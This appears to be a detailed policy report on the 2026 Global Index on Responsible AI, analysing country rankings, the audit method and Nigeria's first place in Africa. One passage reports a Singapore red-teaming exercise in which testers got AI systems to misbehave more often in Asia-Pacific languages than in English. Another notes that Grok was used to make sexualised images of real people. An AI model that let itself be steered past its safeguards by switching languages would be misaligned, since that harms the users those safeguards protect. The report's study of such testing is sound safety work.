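The people who label data and moderate content for AI companies are often in a worse position. They have reported low pay, traumatic material, intense productivity targets and little mental health support. Much of this work takes place in Africa, South and Central America, and Asia, but only two of the 39 African countries and four of the 30 in Asia and Oceania have a framework on labour protections. A labeller in Nairobi who works for a foreign company gets no protection from Uruguay's law and little from EU rules on how employers in Europe use AI.

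The figure for labour protections is 43% of countries in South and Central America and 29% worldwide, so the region is well ahead of most others. Adams and colleagues also describe the region as slightly below average on this subject, but that is true only in comparison with its own average across all 17 subjects.

It is hard to say how many people lack protection. The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work, but that estimate includes many jobs unrelated to building AI and leaves out ordinary employees managed by software.

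The International Labour Organization found that fewer than one in five AI ethics guidelines mention international labour standards, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). This separate study suggests that the neglect of labour is not just a product of the Center's method.

### Women

Gender equality has spread much faster as a subject of AI policy. Researchers found that 29 countries have taken it up since the first edition, one of the largest increases for any subject. Of the 55 countries with a framework, 24 show evidence of implementing it.

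Part of that shortfall arises because the Index gave many European countries credit for EU law but not for the EU's own work to carry it out. In Europe, 24 countries have a framework on gender but only 11 have an initiative, so at least 13 of the 31 countries without evidence of implementation are European.

The frameworks' contents are a more serious problem. Many aim to prevent biased decisions or bring more women into AI jobs. Both aims are worthwhile, but neither helps a woman whose former partner posts a fake sexual image of her. Few governments explain how victims of such abuse can get a remedy.

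Chile's AI policy, updated in 2024, is a good example of the preventive approach. It calls for bias checks from a system's design to its use, training data that represents diverse social groups, and support for women who work in AI. These measures could make a lending program fairer. But a national policy mainly guides the government's own work, so if a biased program denied a woman a loan, she would probably need another law to challenge the decision.

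The Dominican Republic's government built an AI chatbot called SARA for women and girls who face violence. It explains how to recognise abuse and puts users in touch with shelters, legal support and an emergency line. Providing this service places no duty on anyone whose AI products make abuse easier.

Adams and colleagues report that 38% of women have experienced online violence and 85% have witnessed it. These figures cover online violence in general and don't measure how much of it involves AI.

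### Deepfakes, misinformation and technical safety

Implementation is somewhat better for misinformation and violence that AI makes easier. Of the 49 countries with a framework, 29 show evidence of action.

In 2024 Australia made it a crime to use a phone or internet service to share sexual material of an adult without that person's consent. The offence covers material "created or altered in any way using technology", which includes deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos made with AI. It applies to the person who shares the material and doesn't require the company behind an image generator to block requests to create it.

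Lawmakers can also place duties on companies. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images, and the EU's new ban applies to AI systems that make them. The three approaches complement each other because police may never identify an anonymous abuser, and banning the systems won't remove images already online.

The Index can give a government points for a misinformation law that it later uses against its opponents. Adams and colleagues call Bangladesh's 2025 Cyber Security Ordinance a good reference point because it criminalizes using digital tools, including AI, to create or spread harmful content. The ban covers child abuse material but also misinformation. The authorities in Bangladesh used an earlier digital security law to arrest journalists and critics, so the value of banning misinformation depends heavily on who decides what is false.

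The Index treats safety and security as a separate subject, and frameworks on it mostly cover technical matters such as reliability and resistance to attack. About 30 countries have gained such a framework since the first edition, including ten in Europe, nine of them through the EU's AI Act. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and pay too little attention to harm to people.

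The evidence only partly supports this. Safety and security is covered by a framework in 69 countries, compared with 49 for misinformation and violence, but almost the same number of countries have an initiative on each (48 and 47). Fairness and human oversight, which also concern harm to people, have slightly more frameworks than technical safety. Technical failures also hurt people, for instance when a medical program misses a tumour.

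A narrower and stronger claim would be that many safety rules do little about deliberate misuse of a system that works. An app that makes convincing fake nudes may be reliable and secure against hackers, and so may facial recognition that a government uses for mass surveillance.

### The environment

The environment has the fewest frameworks of any subject in the table, with 36, and only six of them are binding. It is also the only one of these subjects that fewer than half of European countries cover. The researchers did not count EU law on this subject, although the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use.

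Viet Nam has one of the more precise standards. A decision by its prime minister in January 2024 requires new data centres on undeveloped sites to have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.4. PUE is a simple ratio:

PUE = electricity used by the whole data centre ÷ electricity used by its computers

If the computers use 100 megawatts, the whole site must use less than 140, which leaves under 40 for cooling, lighting and other needs. The typical data centre in surveys has a higher ratio of total power to computing power, between 1.5 and 1.6.

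The standard sets builders an exact target that an inspector can check with two meters. But it limits waste rather than total use, so a company could build a data centre ten times as large and still comply. PUE also doesn't measure water use, and some cooling methods save electricity by evaporating more water.

A data centre's total electricity use can matter more to the people nearby than its efficiency, as measured by PUE. Adams and colleagues report that Kenya halted a partnership to build a large data centre because the site would have needed nearly a third of the country's current generating capacity.

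Writing better rules also requires better data. Companies seldom publish enough information to show how much of their computing electricity goes to AI, and few governments require them to. Panama's Bill 413 would require organisations that develop AI to "strive" to reduce their carbon footprint, but it had not become law when the Index's report came out. Even if it passes, it would be hard to prove that a company had not tried to reduce its footprint.

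### Languages

AI works better in English than in other languages, and Stanford HAI reports that the gap is wider than global tests suggest. To address cultural and linguistic diversity, 52 countries have an initiative and 47 have a framework.

Singapore supports SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), which provides language models for 13 regional languages, including Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. It is designed to handle users who switch between languages. A national programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars builds on this work. SEA-LION gives developers in the region a better starting point, but no company has to use it or make its own products work in those languages.

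Poor language support is a safety problem. In 2025 Singapore published the results of an exercise in which testers from nine countries tried to make AI systems misbehave in ten Asia-Pacific languages. They succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. A company that tests its safeguards only in English may therefore overestimate how well they protect people who use other languages.

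Adams and colleagues want governments to require developers to use diverse data and adapt their systems to local cultures. A broad requirement could backfire in a small country, where a foreign company might withdraw its product rather than pay to adapt it. Starting with public procurement would be safer. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot until the supplier had tested it in every language that patients speak, and the prospect of a contract would give the supplier a reason to do the testing.

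### Don't general laws already cover these harms?

Some general laws address these harms. In September 2025 an Australian court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake images of women. The regulator brought the case under a 2021 online safety law, not the 2024 criminal offence. Since 2024 the EU has required larger data centres to report their energy and water use under a general energy efficiency law, which is not one of the three EU laws that the Index's researchers accepted.

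Adeleke and colleagues count a framework only if it deals with AI, but for online abuse, researchers also accepted general laws if there was evidence that someone had applied them to a case involving AI. A good law on image abuse might therefore receive no credit until a court or regulator used it against a deepfake and left a public record. So the Index is most likely to underestimate legal protection in countries that have had few such cases or publish few court decisions.

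General laws work best when the victim can see the harm. A woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself knows that someone has wronged her, but a courier who gets fewer orders or a rejected job applicant may not know that software was responsible.

Much labour law protects only employees, and many platforms treat their workers as self-employed. Uruguay's law covers people whom ordinary employment law might miss. The objection is therefore weak for algorithmic management, though it is strong for deepfakes.

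Gaps can remain even where general laws are well developed, as in Britain. The country has long had laws on discrimination and data protection, and its government has mostly relied on existing regulators to deal with AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) identifies problems with existing protections, including a lack of transparency, difficulty identifying what caused a harm, uncertain liability and the lack of an effective remedy.

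### Do such rules reduce harm?

The Index doesn't measure outcomes, and there is little direct evidence about them from other sources. Most of the available evidence is about whether companies obey the rules or change their products.

The existence of a framework for transparency at work is weak evidence that workers are better off, because even a wealthy city can struggle to enforce a simple duty to publish. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain software they use in hiring and promotion. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

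Stronger pressure can bring quicker results. In January 2026 people used Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation. Within days, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The timing suggests that the threat of losing users or paying fines helped, although public anger may have had the same effect. The change may not have reduced abuse overall, because people could turn to other apps.

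Researchers could test whether Uruguay's law works by comparing couriers' pay, accidents and unexplained suspensions before and after it took effect, both in Uruguay and in a neighbouring country where the same apps operate without such a law. Counting complaints would cost less but could mislead, because couriers who receive a written reason for a suspension can challenge it more easily, so complaints might rise even as treatment improved.

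## Which countries rank highest, and how firm are the rankings?

Norway ranks first of the 135 countries with a score of 75.26, ahead of Italy (72.71) and Ireland (71.39). European countries take the first ten places, and eight of the ten belong to the European Union, whose members received credit for EU law. Brazil, in 11th place, ranks highest outside Europe and scores higher than 22 of the 32 European countries in the Index.

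The table shows the highest-scoring country in each region, along with the United States and China. The scores come from Adams and colleagues' country table.

| Country | World rank | Score | Place in its region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 75.26 | First in Europe |
| Brazil | 11 | 63.30 | First in South and Central America |
| Australia | 23 | 56.40 | First in Oceania |
| Japan | 24 | 55.66 | First in Asia |
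| Canada | 25 | 55.09 | First in Northern America |
| United States | 27 | 53.34 | Second in Northern America |
| Dominican Republic | 36 | 47.92 | First in the Caribbean |
| Nigeria | 38 | 45.93 | First in Africa |
| Israel | 41 | 43.75 | First in the Middle East |
| China | 42 | 43.58 | Fifth in Asia |

The Global Center on AI Governance's press release gives Norway a score of 74.66, and its scores for the Netherlands and Canada also differ slightly from the report's. For Norway, 75.26 is the better figure because it equals the average of the country's five published dimension scores. At least one news report gave 74.20, which is Norway's score for a single dimension, AI Use in Public Service. None of these differences changes any country's rank.

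Leading a region means more in some places than in others. The Index covers only two countries in Northern America. The Dominican Republic is far ahead of the rest of the Caribbean, where the average score is 22 and second-placed Trinidad and Tobago scores 26. Israel leads the Middle East even though researchers documented three categories of government misuse of AI in the country. Its CSO Engagement score of 63.84 is the second highest in the world, after Ukraine's.

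### Why Norway is first and China is 42nd

Norway ranks first overall because it has the highest score for Enabling Conditions, which covers general measures such as the rule of law, and because researchers documented no misuse of AI by its government. It ranks fifth on AI Policy, the Index's measure of AI rules, behind the Netherlands, Italy, France and Germany.

Without the penalty for misuse, the Netherlands would rank first with 77.23, France second with 75.61, and Norway third. A single documented case of misuse in Norway would have cut its score to 72.25 and put it just behind Italy. Norway's first place therefore depends partly on the evidence about misuse, which is the most uneven in the Index.

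The United States and China have almost the same score for AI Policy, 51.08 and 50.90. Yet they finish nearly ten points apart. The gap breaks down as follows:

| Source of the US lead over China | Points |
|---|---|
| AI Policy | 0.1 |
| CSO Engagement | 1.5 |
| Enabling Conditions | 7.3 |
| Difference in penalties | 0.8 |
| Total | 9.8 |

Three quarters of the United States' lead over China comes from Enabling Conditions, which mostly cover things other than AI, such as courts, press freedom and access to public information. The total score supports the claim that the United States governs AI better than China only if "governs AI" includes those things. The Index rates the two governments equally on rules and initiatives that deal with AI itself.

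### Why US state laws don't count

Adeleke and colleagues count only national or federal frameworks in the AI Policy score. This matters most in federations, where states or provinces make much of the law. In 2024, for example, Colorado passed a law that requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have counted as a binding framework on fairness if it were national, but as a state law it adds nothing to the United States' score. Canada likewise gets no credit for Quebec's rule that organisations must tell people when a decision about them is fully automated.

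EU law does count, although it is made above the national level. Adams and colleagues accept international rules only if they are binding within the country, so that a government gets no credit for a promise it hasn't turned into law. By that reasoning, EU law gives a worker in Latvia real protection, but state law does the same for a worker in Colorado, and California has more people than most of the countries in the Index.

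There is still a good argument for excluding state laws. Colorado's law doesn't protect people in Texas, so counting it as American law would overstate how well most Americans are protected. The Center could have weighted state laws by the share of the population they cover, but researchers would then have had to search the laws of all 50 states and do the same for every other federation.

If state laws had raised the US score for AI Policy by ten points, the country would have moved from 27th to 20th. The national focus may also help the United States a little, because the index penalizes systems that national governments deploy, and much of American policing is local.

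### How little separates the middle ranks

Differences in rank are a poor guide to differences in score. Norway is 5.8 points ahead of the Netherlands, which ranks fifth. In the middle of the table, 4.8 points separate India in 46th place from Thailand in 60th.

Pakistan, Qatar, Indonesia, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Ghana rank 51st to 56th, with scores within half a point of one another. One extra initiative, such as a workshop, can add 0.36 points to a country's overall score, which would have moved Indonesia from 53rd to 51st.

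In this part of the table, small accidents of research can therefore change a country's rank even before anyone changes the method.

### How the audit tested the ranking

Building an index requires choices that other reasonable people would make differently. Adeleke and colleagues describe a statistical "pre-audit" of the Index that checked how much those choices affect the ranking. The audit recalculated the whole ranking many times with different methods and recorded how far each country moved.

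The recalculation had several steps:

1. **Rescale the indicators.** The audit used seven ways to put them on a common scale. Five are linear, meaning that equal differences in the raw data remain equal after rescaling. One of the five is the Index's own method. Another is the z-score, which expresses how far a country is from the average, measured in standard deviations. The two non-linear methods stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, for example by replacing each value with the percentage of countries below it.
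2. **Change the weights of the pillars.** The audit used the Index's own weights, equal weights, and a set drawn at random within limits.
3. **Change the average.** It combined the pillars with an ordinary (arithmetic) average and then with a geometric one, which involves multiplying scores instead of adding them. Seven scales, three sets of weights and two averages make 42 rankings.
4. **Use ranks instead of scores.** Five more rankings came from methods that look only at who beats whom. In a Borda count, for instance, the best of the 135 countries on an indicator gets 134 points, the next gets 133, and so on.
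5. **Compare the results.** Each country then had 47 possible ranks, from which the audit took a median and a range.

Adeleke and colleagues based each country's published *rank interval* on only the 15 rankings that use a linear scale and an arithmetic average. They dropped the country's highest and lowest ranks, leaving 13. An interval of 40 to 72 means that the country ranked between 40th and 72nd in all 13.

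Unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, an interval of this kind gives no probability that the "true" rank is inside it, because somebody chose the 15 methods. The official rank also needn't be near the middle of the interval. Switzerland is officially 19th, the worst rank in its interval of 7 to 19.

### How far countries move

Under the linear models, 32.6% of countries shift by five places or fewer, and 65.2% by ten or fewer. These shares almost exactly match the widths of the published intervals, so "shift" seems to mean the distance between a country's best and worst rank. The ranks of the other 47 countries can vary by more than ten places depending on the method, including nine that vary by more than 20.

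The rankings are firmest at the top and bottom of the table. Of the 20 highest-ranked countries, 16 stay in the top 20 throughout their intervals, and 16 of the lowest 20 stay in the bottom 20. Of the 20 in the middle, from 58th to 77th, only ten stay within that group, partly because they can leave it by moving either up or down.

The countries below show how much the intervals vary, and their pillar scores help to explain why:

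| Country | Official rank | Rank interval | AI Policy | CSO Engagement | Enabling Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 | 71.2 | 42.9 | 94.1 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5 to 13 | 76.5 | 57.9 | 85.2 |
| Latvia | 9 | 8 to 23 | 64.4 | 12.5 | 84.2 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7 to 19 | 46.9 | 38.3 | 92.2 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 73.0 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 | 50.9 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
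| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31 to 62 | 20.9 | 52.9 | 64.6 |

Norway is first in all 13 results. China has the widest interval of any country, and North Macedonia's is almost as wide.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two countries would change places, since both may move in the same direction when the method changes. A simple check is to compare their pillar scores. The United States is ahead of China on all three pillars and has a smaller penalty, so no set of weights could put China ahead unless the scale also changed. Australia and Japan are practically tied, with Australia slightly ahead on two pillars and Japan on the third, so their order is a matter of chance.

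### Why equal weights matter so much

The Index gives AI Policy six times the weight of CSO Engagement. Equal weights remove that difference, which helps countries with active civil society groups and few government rules. North Macedonia is the clearest case. Its official score is 37.2, but with equal weights it would be:

(20.85 + 52.89 + 64.58) ÷ 3 = 46.1

China's score would fall from 43.6 to 39.8, after the same penalty:

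(50.90 + 33.27 + 48.51) ÷ 3 × 0.90 = 39.8

If we recalculate every country's score this way, North Macedonia rises from 58th to 32nd, and China falls from 42nd to 47th. Ukraine rises from 44th to 26th, the best rank in its published interval. Latvia, where researchers found little civil society activity, drops from ninth to 21st.

Equal weights aren't obviously fairer, because they would give a third of the score to the pillar with the weakest data. Adeleke and colleagues use them only as a stress test. But the Center hopes to raise the weight of civil society in a later edition, and if it does, some countries could climb many places even if their governments change nothing.

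### Why China's interval is so wide

Equal weights lower China only to 47th, so they don't explain how it could fall to 72nd. The most likely cause is how the audit combines z-scores with the penalty for misuse.

The audit set the average z-score at 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and most countries' totals on that scale lie within ten points of 50. A 10% penalty lowers the score of a slightly above-average country like China by more than five points, enough to drop it below a large part of the table. On the Index's own scale, where scores before penalties run from 4 to 77, the same penalty lowers China's score by 4.8 points but affects its rank much less, because the countries are further apart.

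The choice of 50 as the average is arbitrary. If the auditors had chosen 100, a 10% penalty would have removed about twice as many points, although the countries would have been no further apart. China's 72nd place therefore probably reflects how the audit was done more than real doubt about its position. The same problem would explain why other countries with documented misuse, such as Belarus (from 111th to 131st) and Pakistan (from 51st to 71st), can fall so far in the published intervals.

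It would also make Norway's interval look firmer than it should, because all 13 results include the penalty. Norway stays first under every change of scale and weights that the intervals cover, but drops to third without the penalty.

### What the intervals leave out

The published intervals are based on 15 of the 47 rankings and exclude the 32 that use geometric averages, non-linear scales, or ranks instead of scores.

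Geometric averages changed the ranking more than any other choice. An arithmetic average lets a high score in one pillar fully make up for a low score in another, while a geometric average favours countries with balanced results. Because a single zero would reduce an ordinary geometric average to zero, the audit added 50 points to each pillar score first and subtracted 50 from the result. Take two invented countries, with equal weights:

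| Invented country | Pillar scores | Arithmetic average | Geometric average, as in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Unbalanced | 60, 0, 60 | 40 | 34.6 |

Adding the 50 points makes the test much milder, since the unbalanced country would otherwise score zero. This version still moved countries a long way in the rankings, because so many have very low scores on at least one pillar. The effect was greatest when combined with equal weights, which make a low civil society score count for more.

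Adeleke and colleagues say the narrower set of rankings is easier to interpret and closer to the Index's own method. That is a good reason to leave out rank-based methods. A Borda count treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of 30 points, and some others ignore the weights and pillars.

It is a weaker reason to leave out geometric averages. Whether good courts should make up for a lack of AI rules is a question of values, and the Center took a position on it elsewhere when it designed the penalty so that good performance can't fully offset abuse. The UN has used a geometric average in its Human Development Index since 2010, so that a country can't fully make up for poor health with high income. An interval that leaves out the reasonable test that changes the rankings most will understate the disagreement about method. Publishing a second interval with geometric averages would have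 solved this with little extra work, since the audit had already calculated the rankings.

Separately from the intervals, the audit tested how missing data affect the ranks by leaving missing figures out instead of estimating them from similar countries. Leaving a figure out in effect replaces it with the average of the country's other general measures in the same dimension. Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten or more places, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine moved by at least four. The ranks of the first two may therefore depend more on the estimates than on their policies.

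In the other check, the audit left out one indicator at a time. Removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources changed the ranks most, followed by cultural and linguistic diversity and then access to redress. The low-carbon indicator has almost no correlation (0.14) with the rule of law, the only other general measure in its dimension, so removing it takes away information that nothing else in that dimension supplies. This doesn't show whether that information belongs in an index of responsible AI.

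The audit did not test the rules that turn documents into points. It did not check how the results would change if a regulator earned more points than a workshop, if a weak second framework could no longer lower a score, or if EU law counted once. Some of these choices may matter more than the scale or the type of average, particularly for EU members. The audit also could not detect evidence that the researchers missed.

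### Who carried out the audit?

Adeleke and colleagues twice call the audit independent but don't name the auditor. The available evidence suggests the auditor was someone close to the project. Adams and colleagues thank Daniela Benavente for "statistical review of the Index", and for help with its methods and with presenting the findings. Benavente also wrote the methodology that describes the audit, together with six others.

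Benavente is well qualified for the work. She has specialised in indexes of this kind for many years and has worked on the Global Innovation Index, among others, according to a speaker profile from MBRF, a foundation in Dubai (*Dr. Daniela Benavente*). The audit used an adapted version of the COIN tool from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Becker, Benavente and colleagues wrote the tool's manual, the *COIN Tool User Guide*.

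None of this proves that Benavente carried out the audit. But if she did, it would be wrong to call the audit independent, because she helped write the methodology it checked. The Center could settle the question by naming the auditor.

The Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on innovation, has a clearer auditing arrangement. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for intellectual property, explains that the JRC itself audits the index. The JRC does such audits at the request of an index's developers, and the audits are public. An outside auditor can also have reasons to soften its criticism, but readers at least know who is responsible for the findings.

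The Center's audit found some weaknesses, including a partly redundant indicator, problems with missing data, and ranks in the middle of the table that depend heavily on the weights. Outsiders can repeat the calculations because the data and scoring script are public. This makes the lack of a named auditor less serious than it would be for an index with secret data, although few readers will run the script.

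### How other indexes rank the same countries

AI indexes rank different countries highest mostly because they measure different things. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts them into two groups. One measures how far countries have developed and adopted AI, and the other measures governance, ethics and democratic values, though a few indexes measure both.

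Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), now in its eighth edition, belongs largely to the first group. It rates how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. A government could score well by buying good systems and training its staff, even if it told the public nothing about the systems. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index similarly measures how prepared whole economies are, based on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

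The 2026 OECD.AI Index tracks how far countries have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI. It covers research, infrastructure, skills and international cooperation as well as policy. Its standard is a set of principles that governments agreed on, which include supporting the growth of AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI has no separate indicator for research or investment, although a government research centre can count as an initiative on one of its subjects.

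The ranking most similar to the Center's Index is *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group in Washington. It assesses policies and practices in 80 countries against democratic values and international agreements. CAIDP ranks Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom are also in the Center's top ten, but Japan is 24th, Canada 25th and South Korea 37th.

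Two indexes that both start from rights and democracy can therefore rank the same country 20 or 30 places apart. At least some of the gap comes from method, since CAIDP's edition covers an earlier period and fewer countries and considers support for international agreements. South Korea's low score for CSO Engagement (12.67) also lowers its result in the Center's Index. The evidence behind the two results is a better guide to how well South Korea governs AI than their average.

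Chinese researchers have produced indexes that combine the two groups. The AGILE Index, from a team in Beijing, covered 40 countries in its 2025 edition. It measures how advanced a country's AI is, its governance environment, its rules and their effectiveness.

The second ranking appeared nine days after the Center's, at the World AI Conference in July 2026. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes it as a global index of AI governance, published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. The United States came first and China second. According to China Daily, the report praised China for balanced growth, managing risks and sharing the benefits of AI globally.

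The Chinese index puts the United States first and China second. The praise in its report reads like an official position, but any index that rewards advanced AI will tend to place those two countries near the top. The two rankings use different definitions of governance. China has a strong case if governance includes building AI and spreading its benefits, but four categories of documented misuse count heavily against it if governance means protecting people from AI, including from the state's own systems.

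An index can also do without an overall ranking. In *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development*, WITSA, the association of technology industry groups, scores economies on each pillar separately and deliberately publishes no combined rank. This attracts less attention than a league table, and governments may care less about a result they can't compare with their neighbours'. The Center could keep some of that attention by placing countries in broad bands and printing the rank interval next to every score. Readers would then see that Norway and Italy are near the top under most methods, and that the order of Australia and Japan isn't meaningful.

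## Why did Nigeria come first in Africa, and what does 38th place mean?

Nigeria came first in Africa because of its government's rules and programmes on AI. Its AI Policy score of 51.18 is 11 points higher than any other African country's and ranks 22nd in the world, one place above the United States. Its total is lower because of its score on Enabling Conditions, which cover broader matters such as the rule of law and digital skills. It scores 41.76 there, which is 25th among the 39 African countries, and only about 20 countries in the world score lower.

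New Zealand, in 39th place, has the opposite profile. It scores 30 for AI Policy and 84 for Enabling Conditions, and its total is 0.12 points below Nigeria's. Such similar totals are weak evidence that the two countries protect people from AI equally well.

### Where Nigeria gained and lost points

The scores below come from Adams and colleagues, and the places follow from their country table:

| Dimension | Nigeria | African average | World average | Nigeria's place in Africa |
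|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and Safety | 63.45 | 26.36 | 40.05 | 1 |
| Inclusion and Diversity | 52.06 | 16.68 | 34.43 | 1 |
| Ethics and Sustainability | 49.63 | 23.38 | 35.07 | 2 |
| Labour and Skills | 40.85 | 23.30 | 37.57 | 10 |
| AI Use in Public Service | 23.65 | 19.73 | 31.36 | 10 |

Australia, Uruguay, China, South Korea and Japan are the only countries outside Europe that score higher than Nigeria on Trust and Safety. Part of Nigeria's result comes from a new framework on AI safety and security, which only five African countries have gained since the first edition. Its data protection law may also count twice, because data protection is one of the general conditions in this dimension and the law's rules on automated decisions can earn points under AI Policy.

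Nigeria placed only tenth for Labour and Skills, even though its government's best-known contribution to AI is a training programme. The Center's formula gives a programme for three million people the same 2 points as a single workshop. The dimension also covers protection for workers and general measures of skills and labour rights.

Nigeria's weakest result is on the government's own use of AI, where Ghana scores more than twice as high. AI Policy makes up 60% of each dimension, so Nigeria's policy score here cannot be higher than about 39, even if it earned nothing for general conditions or civil society. Researchers found no initiative in Africa on disclosing government algorithms or on buying AI for the public sector. A Nigerian would have trouble finding out whether a ministry used AI to reject their application.

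### What Nigeria's rules require

The Data Protection Act of 2023 is the strongest of the four measures behind Nigeria's result, because it is a binding law. It requires organisations to get a parent's or guardian's consent to process a child's personal data. Adams and colleagues write that the Act also prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing. However, a company can still let a computer decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law allows it, or the person has consented. A lender could rely on the contract or consent exception for many loan applications.

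The General Application and Implementation Directive, which the data protection regulator issued in March 2025, sets out how organisations must apply the Act. It requires stronger safeguards for the data of children and other vulnerable people. It took effect on 19 September 2025, 11 days before the Index's survey closed, so researchers could credit its text but had almost no time to see its effects.

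The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2025 is much broader. It calls for better AI literacy throughout society and a national skills programme that includes teacher training. It is also much weaker, because it guides the government's own work and gives people no rights they could enforce in court.

The 3 Million Technical Talent (3MTT) programme trains people in AI, machine learning and other technical skills, both online and in person. It imposes no duties on companies that develop or use AI. Adams and colleagues present Nigeria as a "bright spot" because it combines this training with legal protection for children's data. That combination is rare in Africa, where only six of the 39 countries have a framework on children's rights and AI, and only three have an initiative in this area.

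### Does anyone enforce the rules?

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which the Act created, has fined large companies. In February 2025 it ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million over its use of Nigerians' data for advertising, and the two sides later settled. In July 2025 it fined the pay-television company MultiChoice ₦766 million (about $500,000), partly for illegally sending personal data abroad. The Meta case suggests that an African regulator can confront a large foreign technology company, even if governments in the region often have little bargaining power.

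Both cases were about how companies collected, used and transferred data, and neither tested the rule on automated decisions, which matters most for AI. To enforce that rule, the commission would have to find out how a program reached its decision and whether a person had any real part in it. Shehu and Onunwa (2025) found in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* that 35 African countries have data protection laws but few have regulators with the technical capacity to audit algorithms. They also found that most of the continent's AI strategies lack indicators or reporting systems to track progress. These findings are about Africa as a whole, and Nigeria's regulator may be better equipped than most.

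Nigeria does not yet appear to have a comprehensive AI law. In early 2026 its National Assembly was considering a digital economy and e-governance bill that would give regulators powers over high-risk AI. That spring, the news site AlgeriaTech counted Nigeria among the African countries advancing legislation. After the Index came out in July, Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* still referred to continuing discussions about the need for such a law. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group that campaigns for freedom of expression, wants the country to base its AI rules on constitutional rights and have independent bodies oversee AI systems.

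A new law might raise Nigeria's score only slightly, even if it helped Nigerians a lot. Suppose the strategy earns 13 of the 16 framework points on a subject, and parliament then passes a law that earns all 16. The Center would average the two, raising the score for that subject by only about 7 points out of 100.

### Did Nigeria really climb 42 places?

Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister of communications, innovation and digital economy, said the country had moved up 42 places and credited "deliberate work" on AI. allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026), a Premium Times story, quotes the figure without giving Nigeria's earlier rank. 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* repeats the climb as fact. If the minister is right, Nigeria was 80th in 2024, but neither the 2026 report nor its methodology gives a 2024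 rank to confirm this.

Even if Nigeria was 80th, the climb is a poor measure of its progress, because the ranks come from overall scores, which Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing between editions. One of the changes in method probably helped Nigeria. In the first edition, the Center adjusted a country's other scores using coefficients based on its general conditions. A country with 50 points for its policies and a coefficient of 0.7, for example, would have kept 35. The second edition instead adds general conditions as a separate 30% of the total. Weak courts or poor digital skills therefore no longer reduce the points for policy, which favours countries with many policies and weak institutions.

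Some of the improvement is surely real, since the strategy and the directive are both from 2025. The Data Protection Act, however, became law in June 2023, before the second edition's study period began. The Center's website has a tool for comparing the two editions subject by subject. The number of subjects on which Nigeria had a framework in each edition would be better evidence of progress than its rank.

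Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Ranks Best in Africa for AI Governance*, reported on 26 June, 12 days before the Index's release, that government officials had claimed Nigeria led Africa. They made the claim at the launch of a UNESCO readiness report and cited a significant climb. The officials may have had another ranking in mind or known the Index's results in advance.

### How firm is first place in Africa?

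The table shows the seven highest-ranked African countries and South Africa, with the range of world ranks each takes under other methods.

| Country | Place in Africa | World rank | Rank interval | Score | AI Policy | CSO Engagement | Enabling Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1 | 38 | 36 to 46 | 45.93 | 51.2 | 26.9 | 41.8 |
| Egypt | 2 | 48 | 39 to 48 | 41.26 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 44.1 |
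| Kenya | 3 | 50 | 50 to 59 | 39.53 | 38.2 | 23.2 | 53.1 |
| Ghana | 4 | 56 | 54 to 62 | 38.43 | 36.3 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| Benin | 5 | 59 | 53 to 62 | 37.01 | 35.8 | 17.8 | 45.9 |
| Morocco | 6 | 63 | 54 to 63 | 35.62 | 29.4 | 22.6 | 52.4 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 7 | 64 | 61 to 71 | 35.18 | 31.4 | 9.0 | 51.5 |
| South Africa | 11 | 77 | 48 to 79 | 29.68 | 10.8 | 43.7 | 62.7 |

Egypt is the only African country whose interval overlaps Nigeria's. Nigeria leads Egypt on AI Policy but trails it on the other two pillars, so their order depends on how the pillars are weighted. If all three pillars counted equally, Egypt would come first in Africa with 41.5, followed by Nigeria with 40.0 and South Africa with 39.1. Nigeria would then be 46th in the world, the worst rank in its interval.

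But equal weights are a severe test. To tie with Nigeria, Egypt would need the Center to raise the weight of civil society from 10% to about 29% and cut the weight of AI Policy by the same amount. Egypt's main advantage is also in the pillar with the least reliable data. So Nigeria's lead over Egypt is fairly firm, and its lead over Kenya and the rest is firmer.

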